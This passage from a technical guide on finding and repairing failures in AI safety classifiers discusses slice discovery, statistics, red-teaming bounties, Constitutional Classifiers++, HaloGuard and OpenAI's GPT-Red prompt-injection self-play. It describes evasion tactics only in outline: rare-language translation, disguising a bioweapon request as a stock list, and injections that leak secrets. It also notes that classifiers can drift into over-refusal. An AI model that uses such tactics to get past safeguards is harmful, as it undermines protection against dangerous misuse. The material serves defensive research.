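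GH-ESD produced 102 slices, while HiBug2 produced 3,666. About 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched a weakness that experts had identified, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, but it had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured them. Both papers deal only with images. The procedure should also work for text, where a model could propose a slice such as "requests that spell a drug's name phonetically" and score each exchange against that description.

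### Learning a slice from a few labels

Once a team suspects a slice, it needs to find the other examples that belong to it. Having people check every example is expensive. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies active learning to this step. An annotator labels examples as inside or outside the slice, and a small classifier learns from the labels.

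The experiment used the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which people had labelled for toxicity. Some slices were comments about an identity, such as "female" or "christian", while others were based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad". The researchers represented each comment by the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. These were taken either directly from its second-to-last layer or through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. They then trained either a small neural network or a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary.

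| Results on the "disagree" slice | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Direct activations, neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Direct activations, SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder, neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder, SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 |

Requesting labels for the comments the small classifier was least certain about worked better than requesting them for a varied or random set. The best result used only 2% of the available labels, though the neural network needed careful tuning.

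An accuracy of 85.8% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the slice's base rate. If one comment in seven belonged to the slice, a rule that assigned no comments to it would score 85.7%, but if half did, 85.8% would be a strong result. The paper also reports the highest test accuracy each method reached, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Precision and recall on the slice would have been more useful.

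Identity slices were easier to learn. With an SVM and the sparse autoencoder, a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy on "female" and "christian", while accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comments in an identity slice share telltale words, which seems plausible, although different base rates could explain some of the gap. A slice defined by language or by a named drug should therefore need fewer labels than one defined by sarcasm or veiled intent. People had already defined every slice, so the experiment shows how few labels a program needs to recognise a known slice, but not whether the method can discover one nobody has thought of.

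### Slices that look bad by chance

A search over many slices will find some that look bad only by luck. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the example of a school district that measures 20 outcomes for an app with no effect. With independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one outcome looks significant.

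Slice searches run far more tests than that. Suppose a team examines 2,000 candidate slices, each with 50 harmful exchanges, and reports any slice where the classifier misses ten or more. The classifier's true miss rate is 8% in every slice but one. Each slice with the 8% rate has a 0.56% chance of reaching ten misses, so the team will report about 11 of them by chance. Their miss rates will average 21% in this data and fall back to 8% in the next batch, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

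The table compares that rule with two stricter ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold to 15 misses out of 50. The other rule is to draw 50 fresh exchanges from each slice that reaches ten misses, and report only the slices that reach ten again.

| Rule | False slices expected | Chance of reporting the bad slice if its true miss rate is 40% | Chance if it is 20% |
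|---|---|---|---|
| Ten misses | 11 | 99.9% | 56% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.01 | 95% | 6% |
| Ten misses, then ten again in fresh data | 0.06 | 99.8% | 31% |

Fresh data removes nearly all the false slices and keeps more of the moderately bad ones, but it takes a long time to collect if the slice is rare. In the running example, collecting 50 fresh harmful exchanges in the rare language would take five days even if the team could find every one.

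The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected proportion of false slices among those reported, where Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting even one. The team ranks the p-values of its L tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L

and reports the first r slices, where q is the proportion of false slices it will accept. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related. Slices that overlap may not meet that condition, so Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which holds under any dependence. On five data sets they took the five worst slices from a plain search by AUC and tested them on separate data. Only one of the 25 passed. When they gave weight to size and class balance, many more did, though on small data sets the test still rejected almost everything.

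*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model's answers to 115 questions about long documents. For 20 of the 34 question properties examined, error rates with and without the property differed by at least ten percentage points in the half of the data used for the search. None of the 20 passed the Benjamini–Hochberg test. Only one passed an uncorrected test, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the other half.

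Their own method, JANUS, shuffles the tags at random to see how large a difference chance can produce. In simulations based on the same questions but with no real patterns, JANUS reported at least one false slice 8.5% of the time, against 1.4% for the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method with the same check on held-out data. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore looks safer.

Strict tests also miss real slices. With 80 examples for the search and 80 for the check, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in only 8.7% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of them. Those simulations put half the examples in each slice, so rare slices would probably be confirmed even less often. A team with so little data shouldn't treat an unconfirmed slice as safe.

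HiBug2's limits on size and margin do not rule out slices that score badly by chance. One of its bear classifiers had an accuracy of 78%, so a slice of ten images that is no harder than average has about a 5% chance of falling more than 20 points below that. The slices were still useful for choosing training images. Adding 500 images chosen from the worst slices raised accuracy to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images.

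### Planted and natural slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers usually test these methods on slices they have planted. They might train a model on photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women, then check whether a method finds the blond men. The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of a method's ten most confident examples that belong to the planted slice.

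Success on one benchmark is a poor guide to success on another. On dcbench, a collection of 886 test cases, Yu and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 36% for Domino on slices planted in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In the GH-ESD paper, Domino scores 90% on a blond-hair task that also uses CelebA. The two tests differ mainly in the planted slice and the model under test.

Natural slices appear to be harder to find than planted ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from the real errors of object detectors and a segmentation model. Three researchers studied the errors to define 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. FACTS, a clustering method, has a precision at 10 of 100% on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark with planted slices of birds against the wrong background. On the GESD detection slices, it scored 28%, while HiBug2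 scored 63% and GH-ESD 73%. FACTS scored lower on GESD partly because it was designed for whole images and the team had to adapt it to individual objects.

GESD is also easier than real use because it replaces the model's output with the correct answer wherever an error falls outside the 42 slices, so a method never has to separate a pattern from unrelated mistakes. Experts could also see the slices by looking. A planted benchmark can rule out a method that fails on it, but a high score is weak evidence that the method will find unknown weaknesses in a safety filter, particularly as most of these tests use photographs.

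### Slices with no examples

None of these methods can measure an error rate on inputs that the data doesn't contain. Suppose one harmful exchange in 100 is in the rare language written in Latin letters, and the classifier misses nearly all of these. A set of 200 harmful exchanges would contain two of them on average, and would have a 13% chance of containing none. It would almost never contain the ten that HiBug2 requires. To get ten on average, the team would need about 1,000 harmful exchanges, which is all the harmful traffic from ten days.

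Methods that propose hypotheses have an advantage here, because a model can describe a situation that is missing from the data. GH-ESD proposed cars heavily hidden by trees as an error slice, but there were too few examples to test this. Chen and colleagues predict error slices outside the data they have searched, either by replacing one tag in a known error slice with a similar tag or by asking a language model for likely failures. They found that performance on the predicted slices was lower than overall performance by 7.6% to 64.6%, depending on the task and the method.

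The team still has to test a prediction of this kind by obtaining inputs that fit the description and running the classifier on them.

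## Red-teaming: finding failures before users do and diagnosing their causes

Inputs that fit a predicted weakness may take months to appear in traffic, so teams also write their own. A tester who knows the rare language in the running example could write ten harmful requests in Latin letters in a morning. Red-teaming can also expose attacks that no user has tried yet, which ranking past traffic can't do. But its results are easy to misread, because testers don't produce failures in the same proportions as users, and a successful attack doesn't by itself show why the classifier failed.

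### What testers look for

A red team's findings depend on who the testers are, what the organisers pay for and how they score attacks. For example, in the bounty programme behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic gave outside testers eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered a top prize of between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a single jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) that worked on all eight. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

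That rule makes sense for finding one method that unlocks everything, but it is a poor way to find weak slices. Suppose a tester translates the eight questions into the rare language of the running example, where the classifier misses 60% of harmful exchanges. If the misses are independent, six or more questions get through 32% of the time. In a language with a miss rate of 20%, ten times the rate in the common languages, that happens about once in 800 tries. Most testers would give up on the second language, and the team's records would not show the problem. In its later campaigns, Anthropic raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question and cut them for narrower ones, which made such weaknesses even less likely to appear.

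Bounties also seldom reward testers for finding harmless requests that the classifier blocks, such as a chemistry student's question. A classifier retrained only on red-team successes will therefore tend to flag more, while relying on users' appeals has the opposite effect. The number of successful attacks of one type is also a poor measure of how common that type is in use, since forty near-identical attacks may only mean that the testers talk to each other.

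### What to record

A useful red-teaming record includes the full input and output, a severity grade, the tester's identity and how much effort they spent. To diagnose a failure, the team also needs the classifier's version, the score it gave the input and the threshold at the time.

The severity grade matters because evading a filter often makes the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on an earlier version of their defence. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. To grade a tester's result, Anthropic first had a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question. Other models turned those answers into a list of key points and checked how many the tester's result contained. A result passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded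 model's answer.

Knowing how much effort it took to find a weakness helps to separate one that anyone could find by accident from one that takes an expert two weeks, but effort is hard to measure well. Anthropic relied on testers' self-reported hours, and for its final system it also estimated the total from server logs by counting five-minute periods of activity.

It helps to know which tester wrote each query. Anthropic counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some participants seemed to be using the free access for other things. It also built a test set of about 7,000 exchanges only from testers whose work was not used in training. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set and make the classifier look better than it is.

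### Four causes of a miss

Before looking for a cause, the team should run the recorded input through the classifier again. If the classifier flags it this time, the fault is probably in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attackers through no matter how good the classifier was. If the classifier misses the input again, the miss usually has one of four causes, and collecting data fixes only one of them.

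| Cause | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier never receives the information it needs | Show an expert exactly what the classifier received, and see if the expert can tell | Change what the classifier receives |
| The labelling policy is unclear | Have several reviewers label the case from the written policy, and see if they agree | Rewrite the policy and relabel |
| The threshold is badly set | See if a small change would catch the miss at an acceptable cost in false alarms | Move the threshold |
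| Training data is missing | Rule out the other causes, then train on a few similar examples and test on others | Collect or generate data |

Training can't make up for information the classifier doesn't see. For a passage x, the best score a classifier can give is P(harmful | x), the share of exchanges containing x that are harmful. Suppose a passage occurs in one harmful exchange for every 999 harmless ones, and only the rest of the conversation tells them apart. A perfect classifier that sees just the passage will score it 0.001. If the team adds many copies of the passage labelled harmful to the training set, the score will rise for all 1,000 exchanges. If it rises enough to flag the harmful exchange, the classifier will also flag the 999 harmless ones.

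Many apparent misses can be policy problems rather than classifier failures. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on its openly released guard model, describes a review of 1,420 apparent errors on English benchmarks. The reviewers judged 731 to be wrong labels in the benchmark, 648 to be real errors and 41 to be ambiguous. By their count, wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. In one apparent miss, the benchmark had marked a request for a joke about men as harmful, so a team that trained on all the apparent misses would have taught its model to block such requests. The company judged the cases against its own policy, and outsiders might find a smaller share of wrong labels.

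In the running example, lowering the threshold for the rare language alone could catch the one daily miss that scores just below it. If that doubled the language's false-alarm rate, reviewers would get about 50 extra false alarms a day, a hundredth as many as if the rate doubled across all traffic. But the other five daily misses score close to zero, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cause too many false alarms.

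Teams can easily blame a failure on missing data too soon. In a multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin training coverage and says these two groups have the smallest share of harmful examples. But its own table shows a smaller share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, than for the Indic languages (28.7%) or the Southeast Asian ones (30.1%). The model wrongly flagged only 22.5% of harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The paper gives error rates for each language group at a single threshold, so a badly set threshold could be part of the problem. Testing other thresholds would take far less work than generating more data.

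The most direct way to test whether a source of attacks is useful for training is a small training run. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an automated system for repairing language models, trains on the same number of successful attacks from each candidate source and measures how much the attack success rate falls on separate requests. Full training then uses only the sources that helped.

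### Constitutional Classifiers++

Missing information clearly caused the weakness in Anthropic's earlier defence. One classifier read the user's request and another read only the chatbot's reply, and testers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. Some replies made no sense without the request, so even an expert who saw only the reply could have missed the harm.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request, then keeps scoring the exchange as the chatbot writes its reply. They used the type of classifier they already ran on requests and gave it the replies as well, without training it specially for the task. Two further redesigns made the defence cheaper to run.

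| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

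The first two rows are the best evidence that context was the problem, because the vulnerability rate and the refusal rate both fell by about half. Moving a threshold would have lowered one and raised the other. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

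Other differences between the two systems may explain some of that improvement. The old system used a smaller model to read the replies, so a bigger model could have done better even without seeing the request. The two systems also guarded different chatbots, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The exchange classifier's drawback was that it needed a lot of compute. In the two-stage cascade, a lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. A first-stage flag doesn't block anyone, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

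The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers the chatbot computes anyway as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. At each token t (a word or part of one) it computes a raw score zₜ, a weighted sum of the activations. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag:

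z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The training labels create a difficulty of their own. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply before it is finished, and most harmful replies begin harmlessly. With ordinary training, an opening that occurs equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges would get a probability of 0.5. The researchers therefore weight the loss towards the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

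loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ proportional to exp(z̄ₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ turns a raw score into a probability, and BCE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability. The probe can now give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, even if the reply later turns harmful. A confident flag anywhere in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. Training on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve the probe.

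The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with the external classifier works well because they make different mistakes. Their rankings of red-team exchanges differed more than the rankings from two external classifiers did. The probe uses information from inside the chatbot that a classifier reading only the text can't access.

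The rate of vulnerabilities fell by a factor of 3.7 between the first system and the last, but the test also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with their grading criteria, raised the top prize and stopped counting queries against a credit allowance. Better guidance and a larger prize should have made attacks easier to find. Removing the allowance may have lowered the rate, because testers who send more queries per idea lower it even if the classifier is no stronger. The final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, and counts of one, two and five are too small to rank the last three systems with any confidence.

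The final system is not the best on every measure. At 10 million exchanges a day, it would refuse about 5,000, compared with 7,300 for the separate classifiers and 3,600 for the cascade. The final system's production figure comes from a month of shadow deployment.

### HaloGuard's weekly competition

Anthropic ran its bounties as separate campaigns, while *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a permanent weekly competition. For four days, participants can submit attacks on an AI agent, a model that can use tools, while HaloGuard screens what reaches it. Over the next three days, the company selects successful attacks and retrains HaloGuard, which then screens the next week's submissions.

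The competition covers harmful content and the theft of secrets, such as passwords that the organisers planted in the agent's system. For harmful content, models grade each answer against a rubric, and the organisers average the grades of several evaluators. For secrets, a program checks for an exact match with the planted value, so a tester can't win with a convincing fake. A filter removes submissions that are too similar to others, and rewards depend on both novelty and quality.

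Astroware AI has not yet published any measured gain from the cycle. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves tracking robustness across successive versions to future work, and its benchmark results don't separate the effect of the competition from that of the synthetic training data. The competition could also miss the guard's worst known errors entirely, because entries must be in English and only successful attacks earn points, while those errors are false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. Some successful attacks will involve harm that appears later, in a reply or a document that the agent opens. Because HaloGuard reads only prompts, retraining it on those attacks would repeat the mistake of adding data when the input lacks the information needed to detect the harm.

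### GPT-Red and self-play

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are inputs that trick an AI system into obeying an attacker. An indirect injection is hidden in material the system reads while working, such as a web page or an email. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The method strengthens the chatbot itself rather than a separate filter, but the process would be much the same for a filter.

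GPT-Red learns by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and a defender train against each other:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender and a single place where an outsider could plausibly plant something.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example to make the defender leak simulated private data, and tries out drafts on the defender.
3. It submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject anything that a real attacker couldn't do, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
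4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both models then update.

As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red must find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as it does on the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model, then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. In an automated exercise based on a public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. On the hardest type of direct injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 had a sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, which was only four months older (The Hacker News, 2026).

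Some of the attackers' wins during training came from badly written rules. In one case, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader would have counted any Chinese text as a violation. A team that trained its model on such cases as failures would teach it to refuse Chinese speakers.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on requests for harmful content. Detecting such requests is the main job of most safety classifiers. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers in the competition scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find types of attack that GPT-Red would not.

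### Do defenders learn only their own attackers' habits?

A defender trained in these loops may learn to recognise the attacks it has met but remain vulnerable to others. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern about training on attacks from people, simpler models or live traffic. These collections are small, so a model can overfit to their patterns and still fail against an attacker who adapts. The same could happen with GPT-Red, which often settled on a narrow class of attacks when OpenAI trained it against a single defender in early experiments.

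OpenAI's first answer was to train the attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine of them, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests GPT-Red was adapting to each. OpenAI's second answer was to keep some tests out of training. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and was later tested on the stronger half and on types of tasks it had never trained on. It resisted more than 50% of the attacks on these tests, and 89% on the one where it did best.

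These tests show that the defence works in new situations. They are weaker evidence that it works against new attackers, because GPT-Red wrote most of the attacks, including five of the six sets of direct injections. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, although the grader wrongly scored one as a success. But those people were attacking older models and had no chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

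Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test. Their system attacks a model with three methods, trains it on the successful attacks, and repeats. It accepts an update only if safety improves and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests nearly as well as the original. They then attacked the trained models with a method not used in training, and compared the results with those of an existing technique that trains one attacker and one defender together.

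| Model | Standard jailbreak prompts: before | One attacker | ReSI | New attack method: before | One attacker | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 85.2% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 100% | 78.6% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek | 35.2% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen | 11.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded. Ministral's results support the worry about overfitting. After training with one attacker, it resisted most of the standard prompts but still fell to nearly four in five attacks of the new type. Training with three sources of attack gave protection that carried over much better to the new type. Qwen did equally well either way, so variety isn't always necessary. DeepSeek learned so little from the single attacker that its result is better evidence about that training run than about overfitting. Zheng and colleagues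 made each comparison only once.

Even with ReSI, 17% to 43% of the new attacks succeeded across the four models tested. Further rounds didn't help, because after one to three updates no candidate met the conditions for acceptance.

So a team still needs attackers whose work it has never trained on. Cunningham and colleagues similarly recommend regular testing by people, because they found that relying on synthetic tests could lead to overfitting. For example, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on their two-stage cascade that worked for all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

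## Deciding which failures to spend data on

After a few months of reading traffic and red-teaming, a team can have dozens of error slices and successful attacks but only enough money to repair a few. Starting with the most common failure is a mistake if a rarer one does far more harm, or if more data would barely reduce the common one.

### A priority score

A simple score takes these differences into account:

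priority = (misses per day × severity × expected share repaired) / cost of the data

The result is the harm a repair prevents each day per dollar spent. Severity is relative to a typical miss in the running example, which counts as 1. The misses per day should be an estimate of all the misses in the slice, because the number reviewers have found also depends on where they looked.

Suppose the team expects new training data to halve the six daily misses in the rare language. The team needs 600 harmful examples, and each costs $40 because one native speaker must write it and another must check it. That comes to $24,000, so the score is 6 × 1 × 0.5 / 24 = 0.125 per thousand dollars.

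Suppose also that a red-team tester gets help with a biological weapon by disguising the request as a laboratory stock list. Nobody has seen this trick in real traffic. The team judges that one such miss does as much harm as 100 typical ones, and that $20,000 of data would stop 40% of them. Because the observed frequency is zero, the score is zero however harmful a miss would be.

The team can use a forecast instead. Say there is a 10% chance that attackers discover the trick in the next 90 days. If they do, the trick will cause five misses a day from then on, and on average half of the 90 days will remain. The expected frequency over the 90 days is 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 misses a day.

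| Failure | Misses per day | Severity | Share repaired | Cost ($1,000s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare language | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 | 0.125 |
| Stock-list trick, observed frequency | 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 |
| Stock-list trick, forecast frequency | 0.25 | 100 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.5 |

The forecast moves the trick from the bottom of the list to the top, but it rests on guesses. If the chance of discovery is between 1% and 20% and the severity is between 10 and 1,000, the score could be anywhere from 0.005 to 10. It is easier to discuss whether the chance exceeds a break-even figure. At a severity of 100, the trick should come first if its chance of discovery is above 2.5%, and people who disagree about the exact chance may still agree that it is higher than that. The red team's record of how much effort the trick took can help them judge.

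### Why past frequency misleads about attacks

How often a type of input appeared last month is a reasonable guide to ordinary use, but attackers switch to inputs that the classifier handles badly. In the running example, when attackers moved 30 harmful exchanges a day into the rare language, daily misses in that language rose from 6 to 24. That would raise the language's score from 0.125 to 0.5.

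Attackers also respond to repairs. Suppose the team halves the miss rate in the rare language, from 60% to 30%, after those 30 exchanges have moved there. The repair would prevent 12 misses a day if the attackers stayed. But if they move again, to a second rare language where the classifier also misses 60% of harmful exchanges, they will cause 18 misses a day there, and the 10 exchanges that remain in the first language will cause 3. The total falls only from 24 to 21, so the repair prevents 3 misses a day and its score drops back to 0.125. When several weaknesses are equally easy to exploit, it makes more sense to score and repair them together.

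### Learning curves for each slice

So far, the expected share repaired has been a guess. A team can estimate it from a learning curve, which relates the error on a slice to the number of training examples from that slice. Over a wide range, the curve often follows a power law:

error ≈ a · n^(−b)

Here n is the number of examples, a sets the overall level of error, and b sets how quickly the error falls. Tae and Whang (2020) introduced *Slice Tuner*, which fits a curve to each slice and uses the curves to divide a data budget. To their knowledge, it was the first system to calculate how much data developers should acquire for each slice.

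Suppose the training set has 200 harmful examples in the rare language and b is 0.5. The miss rate, now 60%, should fall to 30% with 800 examples and to 15% with 3,200. The first halving takes 600 new examples and prevents three misses a day. The second takes another 2,400, costs $96,000 and prevents only 1.5 more misses a day. Its score is an eighth of the first, so the slice may no longer be the best place to spend after the first purchase.

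Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, where b is the exponent of the learning curve. That is four times as much if b is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if b is 0.1. If the curve is nearly flat, the problem may be something other than a lack of data, such as the labelling policy or the information the classifier receives.

To fit a curve, Tae and Whang train models on random subsets of different sizes and measure each model's loss on separate validation data. They give larger subsets more weight, because results from small ones are noisy, and average several fitted curves. Fitting each slice separately would take 500 training runs for ten slices, ten subset sizes and five rounds of updates. Sampling the same percentage of every slice for each run reduces this to about 50, because each trained model supplies a point on every curve.

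The program then chooses how many examples dᵢ to buy for each slice i by solving

minimise Σᵢ eᵢ + λ Σᵢ max(0, eᵢ/A − 1), subject to Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ = B

where eᵢ = aᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−bᵢ) is the predicted loss on slice i, A is the average loss across the slices, cᵢ is the cost of one example and B is the budget. The second sum adds a penalty for each slice that does worse than average, and λ sets how much that penalty matters. Costs do differ between slices. When Tae and Whang paid people online to find photographs of faces, an Indian woman's face took about 105 seconds on average and a black man's about 68.

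This formula gives every slice the same importance, whereas a safety team would want to multiply each slice's predicted miss rate by its harmful traffic and severity. For a small purchase, the priority score then becomes

priority ≈ misses per day × severity × b / (n × c)

and the best plan is to keep buying for the slice with the highest value, recalculating as n grows. (This leaves out the fairness penalty.)

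Careful allocation doesn't always gain much. Suppose a second slice also has six misses a day and 200 training examples, but its b is only 0.1. The team can afford 1,200 new examples, which cost the same for either slice. An equal split would leave 8.2 of the 12 daily misses, and the best split, 917 for the rare language and 283 for the second slice, would leave 8.0. The curves are more useful for showing that new data would help the second slice little, since even all 1,200 examples would prevent only about one of its six daily misses.

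### Where the curves fail

The power law doesn't hold at every dataset size. With very few examples, a model can do little better than guess, though Tae and Whang say tens of examples are usually enough to get past this stage. With many examples, wrong labels and other flaws can create a floor that adding similar data won't lower, so the curve becomes a·n^(−b) + c, where c is now the floor.

The curves are least reliable for rare slices, where they are needed most. In a test on photographs of clothing, the smaller the slice was, the more its fitted curve differed from the others. Tae and Whang also used 500 validation examples per slice, which in the rare language would be all the harmful traffic from 50 days.

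Adding data for one slice can also change the results on others. In one experiment, Tae and Whang kept adding photographs of white men to the training set of a race classifier. The loss rose on most other groups but fell for white women, whose photographs were the most similar. A team that adds many harmful examples in one rare language might likewise improve the classifier on a related language and make it worse on an unrelated one.

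Tae and Whang address this by collecting data in batches and refitting the curves after each one. Their program limits how much a batch can change the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest slices. For example, if two slices have 10 examples each and the plan is to add 10 to one and 40 to the other, the ratio would rise from 1 to 2.5. If the limit on the change is 1, the program collects half of the planned examples, which brings the ratio to 2, and refits the curves before spending the rest of the budget. Tae and Whang report that collecting in batches worked better than spending the whole budget based on the first set of curves.

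### Does targeting beat collecting more of everything?

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) studied a wheeled robot that uses a camera to navigate a simulated office. One AI model looked at the frames around each collision and explained what had gone wrong. Another grouped the explanations into types of failure, such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps that the robot misjudged. The researchers then collected more training demonstrations in the parts of the office where these failures were likely.

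Adding 40,000 samples from those places cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while adding the same number collected uniformly across the building cut it only to 34%.

Gupta and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't report the number of trials or the uncertainty in the three rates. They also say the improvement was in situations where the robot had often failed before. If they tested mainly in such places, the advantage of targeted training might be smaller across the whole building.

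The comparison may still understate the benefit for a rare slice. A robot that fails 46% of the time often runs into difficult places, so uniform collection gives it plenty of useful examples. In the running example, however, a random sample of 40,000 exchanges would have only about a 4% chance of containing a harmful one in the rare language.

### Patching one failure or repairing the group

Gupta and colleagues collected data for whole types of failure, but they didn't test the cheaper alternative of training only on examples close to each recorded collision. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this choice in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from NVIDIA. They argue that most developers wait for an error, patch it and wait for the next. They say developers should instead work out which general condition of the task the error belongs to, then repair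 the model for that whole condition, including cases that haven't failed yet.

Their mathematical argument starts with M situations in which the model fails, all equally common. In each round, one of the M situations comes up at random. If the model still fails on it, the team tries to fix it and succeeds with probability p_R. (The R stands for "reactive".) When s situations remain unfixed, the chance of fixing one in the next round is

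(s / M) × p_R

so the average wait is M / (s·p_R) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

expected rounds = (M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) = (M / p_R) · H_M

H_M, the M-th harmonic number, is roughly ln M + 0.58. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random packets to complete a set of cards and spends much of the time waiting for the last few.

Now suppose the situations fall into K equal groups, each with a common cause. The team tries to repair the whole group whenever any member fails, and succeeds with probability p_P (for "proactive"). It now has K groups to collect where it previously had M situations, so

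expected rounds = (K / p_P) · H_K

If 1,000 situations fall into 100 groups, and a patch has a 50% chance of success and a group repair 10%, patching takes about 15,000 rounds on average and group repair about 5,200. If every situation has its own cause (K = M), patching still takes about 15,000 rounds but group repair takes about 75,000, because each group repair is harder than a patch and fixes only one situation. With these chances of success, the two methods take the same number of rounds when there are about four situations per group.

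Much of the time goes to patching the rarest situations. The first 500 situations take about 1,400 rounds, and the last ten take about 5,900.

Chang and colleagues also model the backlog of failures that a team has seen but not fixed. For the numbers above, their formulas give a peak of about 250 with patching and 230 with group repair, though the backlog then shrinks faster with group repair. Under their formula, a useless grouping leaves a larger backlog than patching would whenever a group repair is less likely to succeed than a patch, although they say it never does. With K = M and the same chances of success as above, the backlog peaks at about 700.

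### How far the model applies

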